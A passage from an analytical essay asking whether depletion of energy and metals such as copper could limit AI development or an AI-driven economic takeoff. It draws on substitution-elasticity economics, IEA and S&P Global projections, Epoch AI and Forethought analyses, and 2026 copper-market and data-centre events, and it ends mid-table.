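Electricity loses its efficiency advantage when it first has to be converted into another fuel. By Biteau's figures, making hydrogen with electricity and then using it delivers only 38 per cent of the original energy. He is right that replacing fossil fuels sometimes wastes energy, but replacing them with electricity in cars and home heating saves a great deal.

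### The pace of construction

The world added about 510 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and 160 GW of wind in 2025, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, up from about 450 and 113 GW in 2024. The world also added roughly 100 GW of batteries, most of which can run at full power for two or three hours.

A gigawatt of solar produces less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear power, because the sun often doesn't shine. If solar panels average 15 per cent of their full output and wind turbines 30 per cent, the solar and wind capacity added in 2025 will produce about 1,100 TWh a year, or 3 to 4 per cent of the world's electricity.

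Michaux estimated in 2024 that a world without fossil fuels would need an extra 48,900 TWh of electricity a year, up from his earlier estimate. Building enough solar and wind to supply it would take about 45 years at the 2025 pace, or about 18 years if yearly additions grew by 10 per cent a year. Both figures leave out demand growth and the replacement of worn-out equipment, so the real transition would take longer. The length of past transitions is therefore a weak guide, since the time needed depends mainly on whether construction keeps accelerating.

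Grid connections seem to hold back solar construction more than manufacturing does. A commenter under *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* says that China claims to have factories able to make about 1,000 GW of panels a year, and that long queues for grid connections generally limit installation. A finished solar farm may have to wait for a new power line or substation, which needs permits, transformers and copper.

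Making the panels also doesn't use up much of the fossil fuel supply. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. At that rate, a year's production of panels takes roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the world's primary energy, and modern panels are probably near the bottom of that range.

The war in the Gulf has given governments another reason to build renewable power. Shafaq News reports that 25 countries have announced new electrification policies since February 2026 and that imports of solar panels and batteries have risen in affected parts of Asia and Africa.

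### What is hard to electrify

Electricity provides only about a fifth of the energy that people and companies use directly. In every scenario in the IEA's 2026 *Outlook*, the share reaches nearly 30 per cent by 2035, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Fuels would therefore still supply most of the energy used directly in 2035.

Heavy lorries now look easier to electrify than they did in 2022, when Biteau treated them as one of the main obstacles. Battery lorries made up more than a fifth of new heavy lorries in China in 2025. Michaux describes a prototype 240-tonne-class mining truck whose 1.4 megawatt-hour battery charges in half an hour. If such trucks become common, mines will depend less on diesel.

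Aircraft are much harder to electrify, because a kilogram of jet fuel holds almost 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery and an airliner has to lift whatever it carries. Airlines can burn fuel made from crops or from hydrogen and captured carbon, but these fuels cost far more than ordinary jet fuel and the supply is tiny. Ships can carry heavier fuels, and Michaux's plan divides the world's fleet between ammonia, biofuels and hydrogen. All three are technically possible, but hardly any ships use them.

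Steelworks, cement kilns and glass furnaces need very high temperatures, which they mostly get from coal and gas. Electric furnaces and hydrogen can replace much of the coal and gas, but Biteau estimates that switching would double the price of the plants' products, and companies rarely scrap a working furnace.

Existing technology can also store energy from summer to winter, but the industry to do it barely exists. Hydrogen could work despite the energy losses, because a grid would need it for only a small part of the year. If hydrogen supplied 5 per cent of a grid's electricity at 38 per cent efficiency, the grid would have to generate about 8 per cent more electricity in total.

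These gaps would make it hard to eliminate fossil fuels, but the depletion argument works only if there is too little fuel for the uses that still depend on it. Aviation and shipping burn roughly an eighth of the world's oil. If cars and lorries switched to electricity, oil output could fall by half and still be about four times what aircraft and ships use now.

### Will energy supply fall before AI matures?

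World energy supply would fall involuntarily only if fossil fuel output dropped faster than other sources could replace it. If all the power from the solar and wind capacity added in 2025 went to electric vehicles, it could replace about 6 per cent of current oil use, but growing demand for electricity already absorbs most of it. Even if every new vehicle were electric, replacing the whole fleet would take some 15 years at about 90 million sales a year. On these figures, a steady decline in oil output of 1 or 2 per cent a year looks manageable, but a sudden decline of 5 per cent a year would cause shortages well before the fleet could be replaced.

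Depletion shows little sign of causing such a drop soon. Daily Sabah's *Strait of Hormuz crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* reports that in the IEA's middle scenario, gas demand keeps rising until around 2035, about five years after oil demand peaks. If investment in oil and gas fell short of what the scenario assumes, many importers could still turn to coal. Hindustan Times' *IEA warns of lasting Hormuz shock, hails India’s clean push* (2026) reports that Asian importers may burn coal for longer for security, even as India nearly doubles the share of its electricity that comes from renewables and nuclear power by 2035. Burning more coal would be bad for the climate, but it would make a fall in total energy less likely.

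War is more likely than depletion to cause a fall in the energy supply, since the blockade of Hormuz cut supply faster than depletion plausibly could. A longer or wider war could reduce supply for years, even if the oilfields were not running down.

A lasting fall in energy supply caused by depletion is therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, and AI may well mature before then. If AI takes until the 2040s, this forecast is less certain, because matching today's oil and gas output would by then depend heavily on fields that companies have yet to develop. But solar and wind should also supply a much larger share of the world's energy by that time, unless delays in grid connections and new mines keep them from growing faster than they did in 2025.

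## Can substitution and invention offset depletion?

Substitution means replacing a scarce input with one that is easier to obtain, such as driving on electricity instead of petrol. Invention can also help by reducing how much of the scarce input each product needs. Biteau's fourth premise is that neither will come soon enough or on a large enough scale. Economists have a theory of when they would be enough, but much of it depends on a number that is hard to measure.

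### How output could last on a finite resource

In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published models of an economy that depends on a resource nobody can renew or recycle. They asked whether people could maintain consumption forever by adding machines, buildings and other capital as the resource ran down.

Whether substitution and invention can offset depletion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs. If copper becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to other inputs and manufacturers respond by using 5 per cent less of it relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. If their equipment requires copper and other inputs in a fixed ratio, the elasticity is zero.

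Stiglitz summarised the results in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979). With a constant population and no new inventions, consumption can stay constant for ever if the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is greater than 1, because capital can then replace the resource entirely. If the elasticity is exactly 1, production always needs some of the resource, but the amount can shrink towards zero, so consumption can last only if capital's share of national income is larger than the resource's. If the elasticity is below 1, output must eventually fall unless invention prevents it.

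The condition about shares follows from simple arithmetic. Nordhaus's small model has an elasticity of 1, with exponents of 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for resources, so doubling capital allows the same output with a quarter of the resource. Suppose steady investment adds as much capital every 30 years as exists today. Resource use after *t* years is then 1/(1 + *t*/30)^2 of its present level, and all future use adds up to 30 years' worth at today's rate. A stock that would run out in 30 years at that rate could therefore last for ever. If the exponents were swapped, resource use would fall so slowly that no finite stock would be enough.

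This calculation assumes that capital never wears out. If a fixed percentage wears out each year, an economy with constant output eventually cannot spare enough output to replace it all and still add more, so it needs invention as well. Stiglitz's condition for invention is that the amount people can make from each unit of the resource must keep rising at some steady rate. If it rises by 2 per cent a year, people can cut their use by 2 per cent a year without making less, and all future use adds up to 50 years' worth at today's rate.

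### A small cost share can be misleading

These results concern the infinite future. For a takeoff, it matters more how far output could rise while the supply of some resource stays fixed. The usual formula is

*Y* = [*a* × *R*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *X*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *Y* is output, *R* the resource, *X* all other inputs combined, *a* the resource's initial share of costs, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution. *Y*, *R* and *X* all start at 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *R*^*a* × *X*^(1 − *a*).

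Suppose the resource accounts for 5 per cent of costs, its supply is fixed, and all other inputs grow tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.95/10), or about 6.9 times its starting level. However large *X* becomes, output cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

| Elasticity | Output when other inputs grow tenfold | Highest possible output | Resource's share of costs after the tenfold growth |
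|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 times | No limit | 1.6% |
| 1 | 8.9 times | No limit | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 20 times | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | Almost 100% |

The resource begins with the same 5 per cent share in every row, yet in the last row it stops nearly all growth. A small cost share means that a slight change in supply would have a slight effect, but it is no guide to what would happen if the rest of the economy grew tenfold.

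The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. If half the supply of the same resource vanished while other inputs stayed the same, output would fall by about 5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, but by about 41 per cent at 0.05. The lower elasticity is more realistic for the first weeks of a shortage, when a factory can only use the machines it has. *Nonrenewable Resource Allocation under Intertemporally Dependent Demand* explains that companies must change their processes and order and install new equipment before they can switch away from an energy source. Energy demand therefore responds more to prices in the long run than in the short run, and the response to the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 may have been incomplete even several years later.

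### Estimating the elasticity

Most attempts to estimate the elasticity use records of past prices and spending. Stiglitz reasoned in Smith's volume that if the elasticity were far below 1, resources that became scarcer would take a rapidly growing share of national income. He saw few such shifts over the previous century. In the clearest case, land's share had fallen from as much as half of national income to far less, even though many more people were living on the same amount of land.

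This may have happened because people found it easy to use other inputs in place of land, or because inventions such as better seeds made each hectare more productive. Nordhaus describes the same ambiguity for fuels. Relative to American wages, coal and oil were between five and six and a half times cheaper in 1970 than in 1880, though he found no further fall in either price between 1970 and 1989. The earlier fall could have happened even with an elasticity below 1 if invention reduced the need for fuel quickly enough. Past success may therefore have depended on continued invention, and it does not show that resources are easy to replace with existing technology.

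Stiglitz knew of no convincing test of whether the elasticity falls as a resource becomes scarcer, and he suspected that the data were too imprecise to tell. The easiest replacements usually come first. For example, aluminium works well in overhead power lines but is harder to use in a compact motor.

The elasticity can also be higher for a whole economy than for any one factory. Even if cars and schools each needed a fixed amount of steel, people could save steel by buying fewer cars and more education.

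The highest possible output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is uncertain. Economists have much more data on labour and capital than on resources, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between those two. If the elasticity for the resource in the example were in the same range, the highest possible output would be between about 12 times and about 500 million times its starting level. Only a ceiling near the lower end would matter in practice.

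### How much scarcity slows ordinary growth

Nordhaus estimated the effect of resource scarcity on growth by comparing world output between 1980 and 2050 with what it would be if every scarce resource were available in unlimited quantities at the prices of the time.

| Constraint | World output lost by 2050 | Reduction in yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
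| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Climate change | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.309 |

In all, scarcity lowers growth in output per person from 1.6 to about 1.3 per cent a year. Fuels and minerals, the two items that concern depletion, account for 0.18 percentage points of that reduction. The estimate for fuels comes from an energy model that Nordhaus built in the 1970s, and the one for minerals comes from a detailed study of copper that he extended to other metals. He called all these figures extremely tentative. They apply to an economy growing at 2.6 per cent a year.

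At that rate, output would grow about sixfold in the 70 years. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would grow that much in seven years. If the loss from depletion depends only on how large the economy becomes, it would reduce growth by nearly 2 percentage points a year, to about 28 per cent. But this extrapolation assumes that people could make in seven years the substitutions that Nordhaus spread over 70, so it probably understates the loss.

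### The ecological economists' objections

Ecological economists treat the economy as part of the physical world and think the standard theory ignores what production physically requires. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who helped found the school, replied to Stiglitz in Smith's volume, accusing him and Solow of a "conjuring trick". In their formula, a tiny flow of resources can support any level of output given enough capital, but capital is itself made from resources. Georgescu-Roegen argued that workers and machines can reduce waste but cannot create the material they work on.

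The formula does include the resources needed to make capital, because new machines are part of the output that resources help to produce, but it allows those machines to contain too little material. In the calculation with 30 years of supplies left, by the time capital has grown tenfold, each unit of output needs only a hundredth as much of the resource. A lorry or a blast furnace cannot be made with a hundredth of the material, so Georgescu-Roegen is right that physical capital could not replace materials for ever. But we cannot tell from his argument whether this limit would matter after the economy had doubled or only after it had grown a thousandfold.

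He also objected to the use of historical data, most of which come from a century of unusually rich mineral supplies. He compared relying on these data to watching someone until age thirty and concluding that they will never have hardened arteries. Stiglitz had said that pessimists needed to show that the elasticities were low, and Georgescu-Roegen answered that optimists had never shown they were high.

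Georgescu-Roegen's best-known argument is about entropy, a measure of the energy in a closed system that can no longer do work. Burning coal turns concentrated energy into scattered heat that nobody can use again. He concluded that humanity is using up a fixed inheritance and that every luxury shortens the life of the species. Nordhaus put the extra cost of entropy at zero in his table of growth effects. The useful energy in coal and oil is already part of their value, so counting entropy separately would count the same scarcity twice. The earth also receives new energy from the sun, and Georgescu-Roegen himself wrote that the entire stock of natural resources was worth no more than a few days of sunlight. By 1979 he thought that a scarcity of matter might prove more serious than a scarcity of energy.

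Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist at the business school INSEAD, argued against Georgescu-Roegen's pessimism about entropy but later came to doubt that growth would last. He and his colleague Benjamin Warr developed a theory in which growth depends on useful work, meaning the motion, heat and light that people get from fuel after losses in engines and power stations. Better engines make useful work cheaper, which raises demand and pays for larger factories that reduce costs further. On this theory, energy matters much more to output than its share of costs suggests.

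In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) reports that a model based on useful work reproduced the economic growth of the United States and Japan from 1900 to 1998 without the general term for technical progress that standard models need. Most of the improvement in American power stations and engines came before 1970. Ayres predicted that American growth could soon stop because further gains were slowing and fuel was no longer getting cheaper.

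A severe recession did follow in 2008, but the American economy is now more than a third larger than it was in 2006. Ayres's figures also show that useful work per unit of American output stopped rising in the mid-1970s and fell sharply in the 1980s, so the relationship is looser than the theory's close fit suggests. Electric cars and heat pumps have since provided another way to get more useful work from the same primary energy. If energy is as important as Ayres believed, a robot economy would need a lot of it, but could also build much of the supply itself.

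Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, accepts that people can shift their spending towards things that need little material. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) supposes that the supply of food, energy and materials has stopped growing and makes up half the economy. If the whole economy still grows tenfold each century, the physical part shrinks to 5 per cent of it after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Murphy finds this absurd, because essentials would become almost free, and one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He therefore expects their price to settle at a level that ends growth, probably well within a century. For example, if the physical share could never fall below a quarter, the economy could at most double after physical growth stopped.

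Murphy's calculation assumes that the prices of physical goods stay the same relative to everything else. If they rise, people can keep spending half their income on physical goods while the economy grows. For example, if the supply of physical goods is constant and the quantity and quality of everything else improve by 4.6 per cent a year, measured growth is half that, 2.3 per cent. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. Growth eventually stops only if the elasticity is below 1, because the scarce goods then take an ever larger share of spending. Murphy is in effect arguing that the elasticity is low, which is plausible for food and energy but needs evidence.

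Land is a partial counterexample because its share of income fell even though it is essential and fixed in supply. But farmers replaced land partly with fossil fuels, through fertiliser made from natural gas and tractors that burn diesel.

Murphy is more convincing about the limits to efficiency. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of the energy they receive into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum efficiency. The steady improvement Stiglitz assumes therefore cannot continue for ever just by refining the same machines. People also have to find new ways to meet the same needs, such as replacing a flight with a video call.

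### Fixed inputs in an automated economy

Today an economy can build more machines quickly but cannot quickly add workers. AI could remove that bottleneck, because making more chips would allow more AI workers to run. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examine whether output could then grow by at least 30 per cent a year. One objection they consider is that inputs which investment cannot increase, such as land, would soon limit this growth.

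Their test adds two numbers. The first, 0.32, comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose findings imply that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25 per cent. The second, *d*, is defined so that doubling all the inputs that investment can increase multiplies output by 2^*d*. Growth keeps accelerating if *d* + 0.32 is more than 1, so *d* must exceed 0.68, which means the fixed inputs must account for less than 32 per cent of costs.

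With Nordhaus's shares of 10 per cent for land and 10 per cent for natural resources, *d* is 0.8, which passes the test. If the elasticity is 1, those shares never change. But in the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, the resource's share rises from 5 to 32 per cent once the other inputs have grown about ninefold. By then output is about six times its starting level, and its growth begins to slow. With an elasticity of 0.2, the slowdown begins before output has even doubled. The test is therefore much less reassuring about how far a takeoff could go than about its start.

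Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even these inputs are far from fully used. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the earth receives far more energy from sunlight than people use. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if resource use has to grow in proportion. At 30 per cent growth a year, that would take about 18 years.

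This argument concerns the stock of land and the total flow of sunlight, and does not establish that anyone could build solar farms and transmission lines at that speed. They list land, energy and capital as the most likely bottlenecks, and leave out metals. On capital, they note that China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent in single years, and they think AI could help an economy double the 15 per cent rate.

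Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the growth of the human population. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth accelerates by another factor of ten. This estimate is weak because it rests on only one case. They give their other arguments more weight and judge it unlikely that fixed inputs will prevent growth of 30 per cent.

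The economist Samuel Hammond answered them in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. Bloom and colleagues found that each discovery takes more and more research, and Hammond expects the return to extra research to keep falling towards zero instead of staying at 0.32. If it fell to 0.1, growth could keep accelerating only if the fixed inputs made up no more than 10 per cent of costs. Nordhaus's 20 per cent would then be too high for growth to keep accelerating, even with an elasticity of 1.

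Hammond also argues that demand would lag behind production, because people have limited time and attention to consume things, and that present institutions could not cope with such rapid change. Little of this depends on depletion, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent even with cheap nuclear fusion. His point about research does affect the depletion argument, though, since finding substitutes also takes research.

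### Would faster research speed up substitution as much as demand?

If output grows at a rate *g* and resource use per unit of output falls at a rate *e*, total resource use grows at about *g* − *e*. On Murphy's figures, world output has grown by about 3 per cent a year and energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 1 per cent a year, so energy use has risen by about 2 per cent a year. If AI multiplied both rates by ten, energy use would grow by about 20 per cent a year.

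| | Years for output to grow tenfold | Energy use at the end, compared with today | Total energy used on the way, in years of present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 77 | 4.6 times | 182 |
| Growth and efficiency gains both ten times faster | 7.7 | 4.6 times | 18 |
| Growth ten times faster, efficiency gains unchanged | 7.7 | 9.3 times | 28 |

A fast-growing economy would therefore use much less energy in total to reach a given size than a slow-growing one, even if invention did not speed up, and would be less likely to exhaust a stock before reaching that size. The rate of supply is the harder problem, because within eight years producers would have to supply about five to nine times as much energy a year as they do now. Metals would pose the same problem, and new mines take much longer than eight years to open.

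AI would speed up some parts of research more easily than others. It could find and simulate large numbers of new battery chemistries, but someone would still have to build pilot plants and check whether a material corrodes or a battery ages badly. Some of those tests take years unless engineers find reliable ways to shorten them. Research also can't help much where a machine is already close to its physical limit. A motor that is 90 per cent efficient can deliver at most about a ninth more work from the same energy.

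Fast growth would make it easier to put new designs to use, though. If nobody scrapped anything, nearly three-quarters of all equipment would be less than five years old at 30 per cent annual growth, compared with about a seventh at 3 per cent. Companies in an industrial explosion could therefore adopt new designs without waiting long for old machines to wear out, which would narrow the gap between short-run and long-run elasticity.

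Much therefore depends on whether the better designs exist before the factories multiply. In a software intelligence explosion, research would speed up before demand for metals rose much, giving AI systems time to design machines that use abundant materials. If robots instead began copying themselves with today's designs, each doubling would require as much copper as all existing robots contained, and substitutes would help only with later generations.

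## Do energy and materials hold back AI development?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could find better methods of training and running models (the software loop), design better chips for existing factories to make, or use robots to build more chip factories and run the mines that supply them.

Forethought, a research group, measures AI progress by effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for better software. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the calculations, effective compute doubles.

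| Loop | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Chance that progress would accelerate | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Better chips | Many months, to refit factories and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| More chips | Years, to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, with energy captured on earth |

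Forethought calls these numbers very rough. Each is the chance for one loop on its own, once AI does all the work in it, and leaves out obstacles such as regulation and war.

The first loop needs almost no new material. The second needs new chips, but a better chip doesn't have to contain more silicon or copper than the one it replaces. Only the third needs much more mined material, and it has the least room to grow. Forethought accepts that the third loop could weaken if scarce resources take more and more work to extract, but adds that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. The long fall in metal prices during the 20th century supports this, although the energy used per tonne of copper has risen since 1970.

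Depletion could therefore slow the software loop only by limiting the supply of computing power, and it would have to do so quickly. A three-month loop could repeat nearly 70 times in the 17 years between finding a copper deposit and opening a mine.

### Does research need ever more computing?

Researchers need chips to test ideas about AI, because they test them by training models. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has a tenth as many chips on average. Critics of the software loop expect this shortage to stall it.

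The substitution formula in the previous section shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Ten times as much thinking with the same number of experiments would multiply research output by only 1.8, and no amount of thinking could more than double it.

The usual reply is that if software becomes ten times as efficient, a fixed number of chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind, so both inputs grow. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and abandon hopeless ones sooner.

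This works only if small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave. Some methods that help small models fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them near full size, and full size keeps growing. A tenfold gain in efficiency might then allow one larger test instead of ten more. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research thinking yields 1.2 doublings of software progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow down if the true figure were below 1, which is well within that range, so the critics could be right.

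A developer short of chips could also take them from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. If developers could afford to outbid the current users, they could therefore run many more experiments before the world had to make more chips.

If the critics are right, AI progress depends on building more chips and data centres, and on the electricity and metal that these need.

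### AI's share of copper demand

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) projects that world copper demand will grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. It attributes 2 million tonnes of the increase to AI, including the copper for power supply, though a chart in the same study attributes only 10 per cent, or about 1.4 million tonnes. The larger figure is a seventh of the growth and about 5 per cent of demand in 2040. Electric cars, renewable power and grids account for half of the growth, and ordinary uses such as buildings and appliances for more than a third.

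Data centres' near-term share of copper demand is also small. S&P Global expects companies to add up to 30 gigawatts of data centres a year until 2030, using 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. That comes to 0.9 to 1.2 million tonnes a year, or 3 to 4 per cent of present demand. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites a lower 2025 estimate from the IEA of 512,000 tonnes in 2030, about 2 per cent of 2024 demand. One reason may be that S&P Global counts duplicate power equipment kept in case of failure.

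S&P Global warns of a copper shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040. It expects mine output to rise from 23 million tonnes to 27 million in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 as old mines run down, while recycling supplies another 10 million. If AI added nothing to demand, the shortfall would still be 8 million tonnes.

A shortfall of this kind measures how far present plans lag behind expected demand, since nobody can use copper that hasn't been produced. Prices would rise until some buyers gave up or producers expanded. The supply figures cover operating mines and known projects, not all the ore that companies could mine. Most of the study's sponsors are mining companies, which would gain from the faster permits it calls for, although S&P Global takes sole responsibility for the analysis.

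The IEA expects copper demand to grow only half as much by 2040, by about 7 million tonnes, according to *Acid test*, a 2026 article on the news site Mining.com. Combined with S&P Global's supply figures, that would leave a gap of roughly 3 million tonnes. The IEA's own projection is that, on current plans, copper supply will fall about 25 per cent short of demand in 2035. A year earlier it had projected a 30 per cent shortfall, which narrowed as new projects advanced, particularly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia.

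### Can AI companies afford the copper?

Copper appears to be a small part of the cost of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. S&P Global's figure of 47 tonnes of copper per megawatt for a Chinese centre of this type implies about 8,000 tonnes. At the end of November 2026, that much copper would have cost $97 million, or 1.5 per cent of the site's estimated cost. If the price of copper had been three times as high, the site would have cost about 3 per cent more.

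Copper matters more for the equipment that delivers the power. The IEA estimates that it makes up 10 to 15 per cent of the price of transformers and power cables, so a tripling of the copper price would raise the price of that equipment by 20 to 30 per cent. Builders of ordinary housing or grids in poor countries would probably cut back long before AI companies did.

### The copper market in 2026

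Copper reached a record $14,875 a tonne in London on 10 September 2026 (finanzen.at, *Copper price closes in on new record as Shanghai, London warehouses empty*, 2026). By 25 November it had fallen 22 per cent, to $11,596 (finanzen.at, *Copper price sinks to 2026 low*, 2026). The price fell far too fast for any change in the world's ore to be the cause.

Much of the September price came from a proposed US duty of 15 per cent on refined copper from 2027. Traders shipped metal to the United States before the duty could take effect, and by late September American warehouses held about 69 per cent of the copper that the exchanges track. Buyers in London and Shanghai were short of metal even though total exchange stocks had grown by a third since the start of the year, according to finanzen.at's *Copper price pauses below record as China's imports slump* (2026). Mint's *Why copper is hitting record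 highs* describes demand at the time as tepid.

Copper prices then had their sharpest monthly fall since September 2011, ending November at $12,175. Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026) attributes the fall to a stronger dollar, expectations of higher interest rates and investors' retreat from AI.

Copper is still expensive, at roughly $8,500 in 2013 dollars. That is a little more than it cost in 1900, which fits the depletion argument. World mine output also fell by 1.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, and scarcity would be a natural explanation.

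Accidents account for much of the fall, though. A mudflow in September 2025 halved that year's output at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines, and the IEA does not expect a full recovery until 2028. Seismic damage and flooding cut production at Kamoa-Kakula in the Congo. Disruptions reduced world copper output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, about as much as S&P Global expects AI to add to yearly demand over 15 years.

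The war in the Gulf has also made copper harder to produce. Mines get more than 15 per cent of new copper by dissolving it out of ore with sulphuric acid. Producers make the acid from sulphur, and half of all seaborne sulphur normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. China then banned exports of the acid from May until the end of the year. The IEA warned that some copper plants that use the acid might have to cut production.

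In the first half of the year, however, output from acid-based plants rose by 4.3 per cent. Acid makes up about 13 per cent of an average plant's costs, and the copper price had risen enough to cover the increase. Two mines in Chile were bringing idle capacity back. The half-year figures include only two months of the Chinese ban, so its worst effects may have come later.

### Electricity and equipment

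Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, with consumption at centres built for AI tripling. The increase of 465 TWh is less than half of what the solar panels and wind turbines added in 2025 should generate each year.

The world can therefore generate enough electricity for AI, but companies want it in a few places and at short notice. S&P Global estimates that data centres' share of American electricity could rise from 5 per cent in 2025 to as much as 14 per cent in 2030. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but power stations and transmission lines take longer.

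The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor. A shortage of this memory developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

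Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas power stations next to their data centres. To make the supply reliable, they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the centre uses. They also have to find turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

These bottlenecks slow AI down. Investment has boomed since the IEA's 2025 projection, but the agency has barely changed its figure for 2030 because it doubts that suppliers can deliver faster. Growth is still rapid, though. Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

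Electricity use is also a poor measure of what AI can do. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Companies have used part of this gain for more demanding work, such as making videos or running AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If power became scarce, they could drop the least valuable of these uses first.

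The copper problem is partly a shortage of grid equipment such as transformers. In *IEA warns copper and mineral supply shortages threaten grid expansion*, Mishra (2026) reports the IEA's warning in *World Energy Outlook 2026* that planned grid expansion will need copper and equipment already in tight supply. A manufacturer with plenty of copper would still need more factory space and trained workers to make more transformers.

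### Plenty of power but too few chips

China is a useful test of whether energy is the main obstacle, because it has abundant electricity and builds power stations quickly. Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this was only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

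Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing per unit of electricity. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's chip shortage mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia's chips should do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times now.

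American export controls account for much of this, since they keep Huawei from buying the best memory and manufacturing equipment. Comparing two sites can't establish how much computing each country has in total, because China may spread its chips over more places, but it does show that cheap and plentiful energy is not enough. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power supply will roughly double by early 2028, while its computing capacity grows by about three-quarters.

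Other materials are scarce for political reasons too. Gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics, costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, which restricts exports. Depletion would make it expensive in China as well. The war disrupted helium production in Qatar, the largest exporter, and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) notes the effect on semiconductor manufacturing, which requires helium.

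### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that CNBC had counted 41 measures in ten states, which would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

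Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints concern who pays for the resources and who lives beside the data centres. The IEA finds that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share its fixed costs.

Developers can ease some local opposition to data centers by paying for their own power lines, cooling their servers with less water, or compensating residents. They can also build elsewhere, since one town's restrictions don't apply in the next. If many states or the federal government adopted similar restrictions, developers would have fewer places to build in the United States, and some construction would probably move abroad.

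### Which constraints come from depletion?

The table sorts the current constraints by their main cause.

| Constraint | Main cause | What would ease it | Role of depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and chip packaging | Factory capacity | New production lines | None |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Factory capacity | Larger factories, if makers trust that orders will last | Slight, through the price of copper |
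| Grid connections and power lines | Permits and slow construction | Faster approvals, or power stations on site | Slight, for the same reason |
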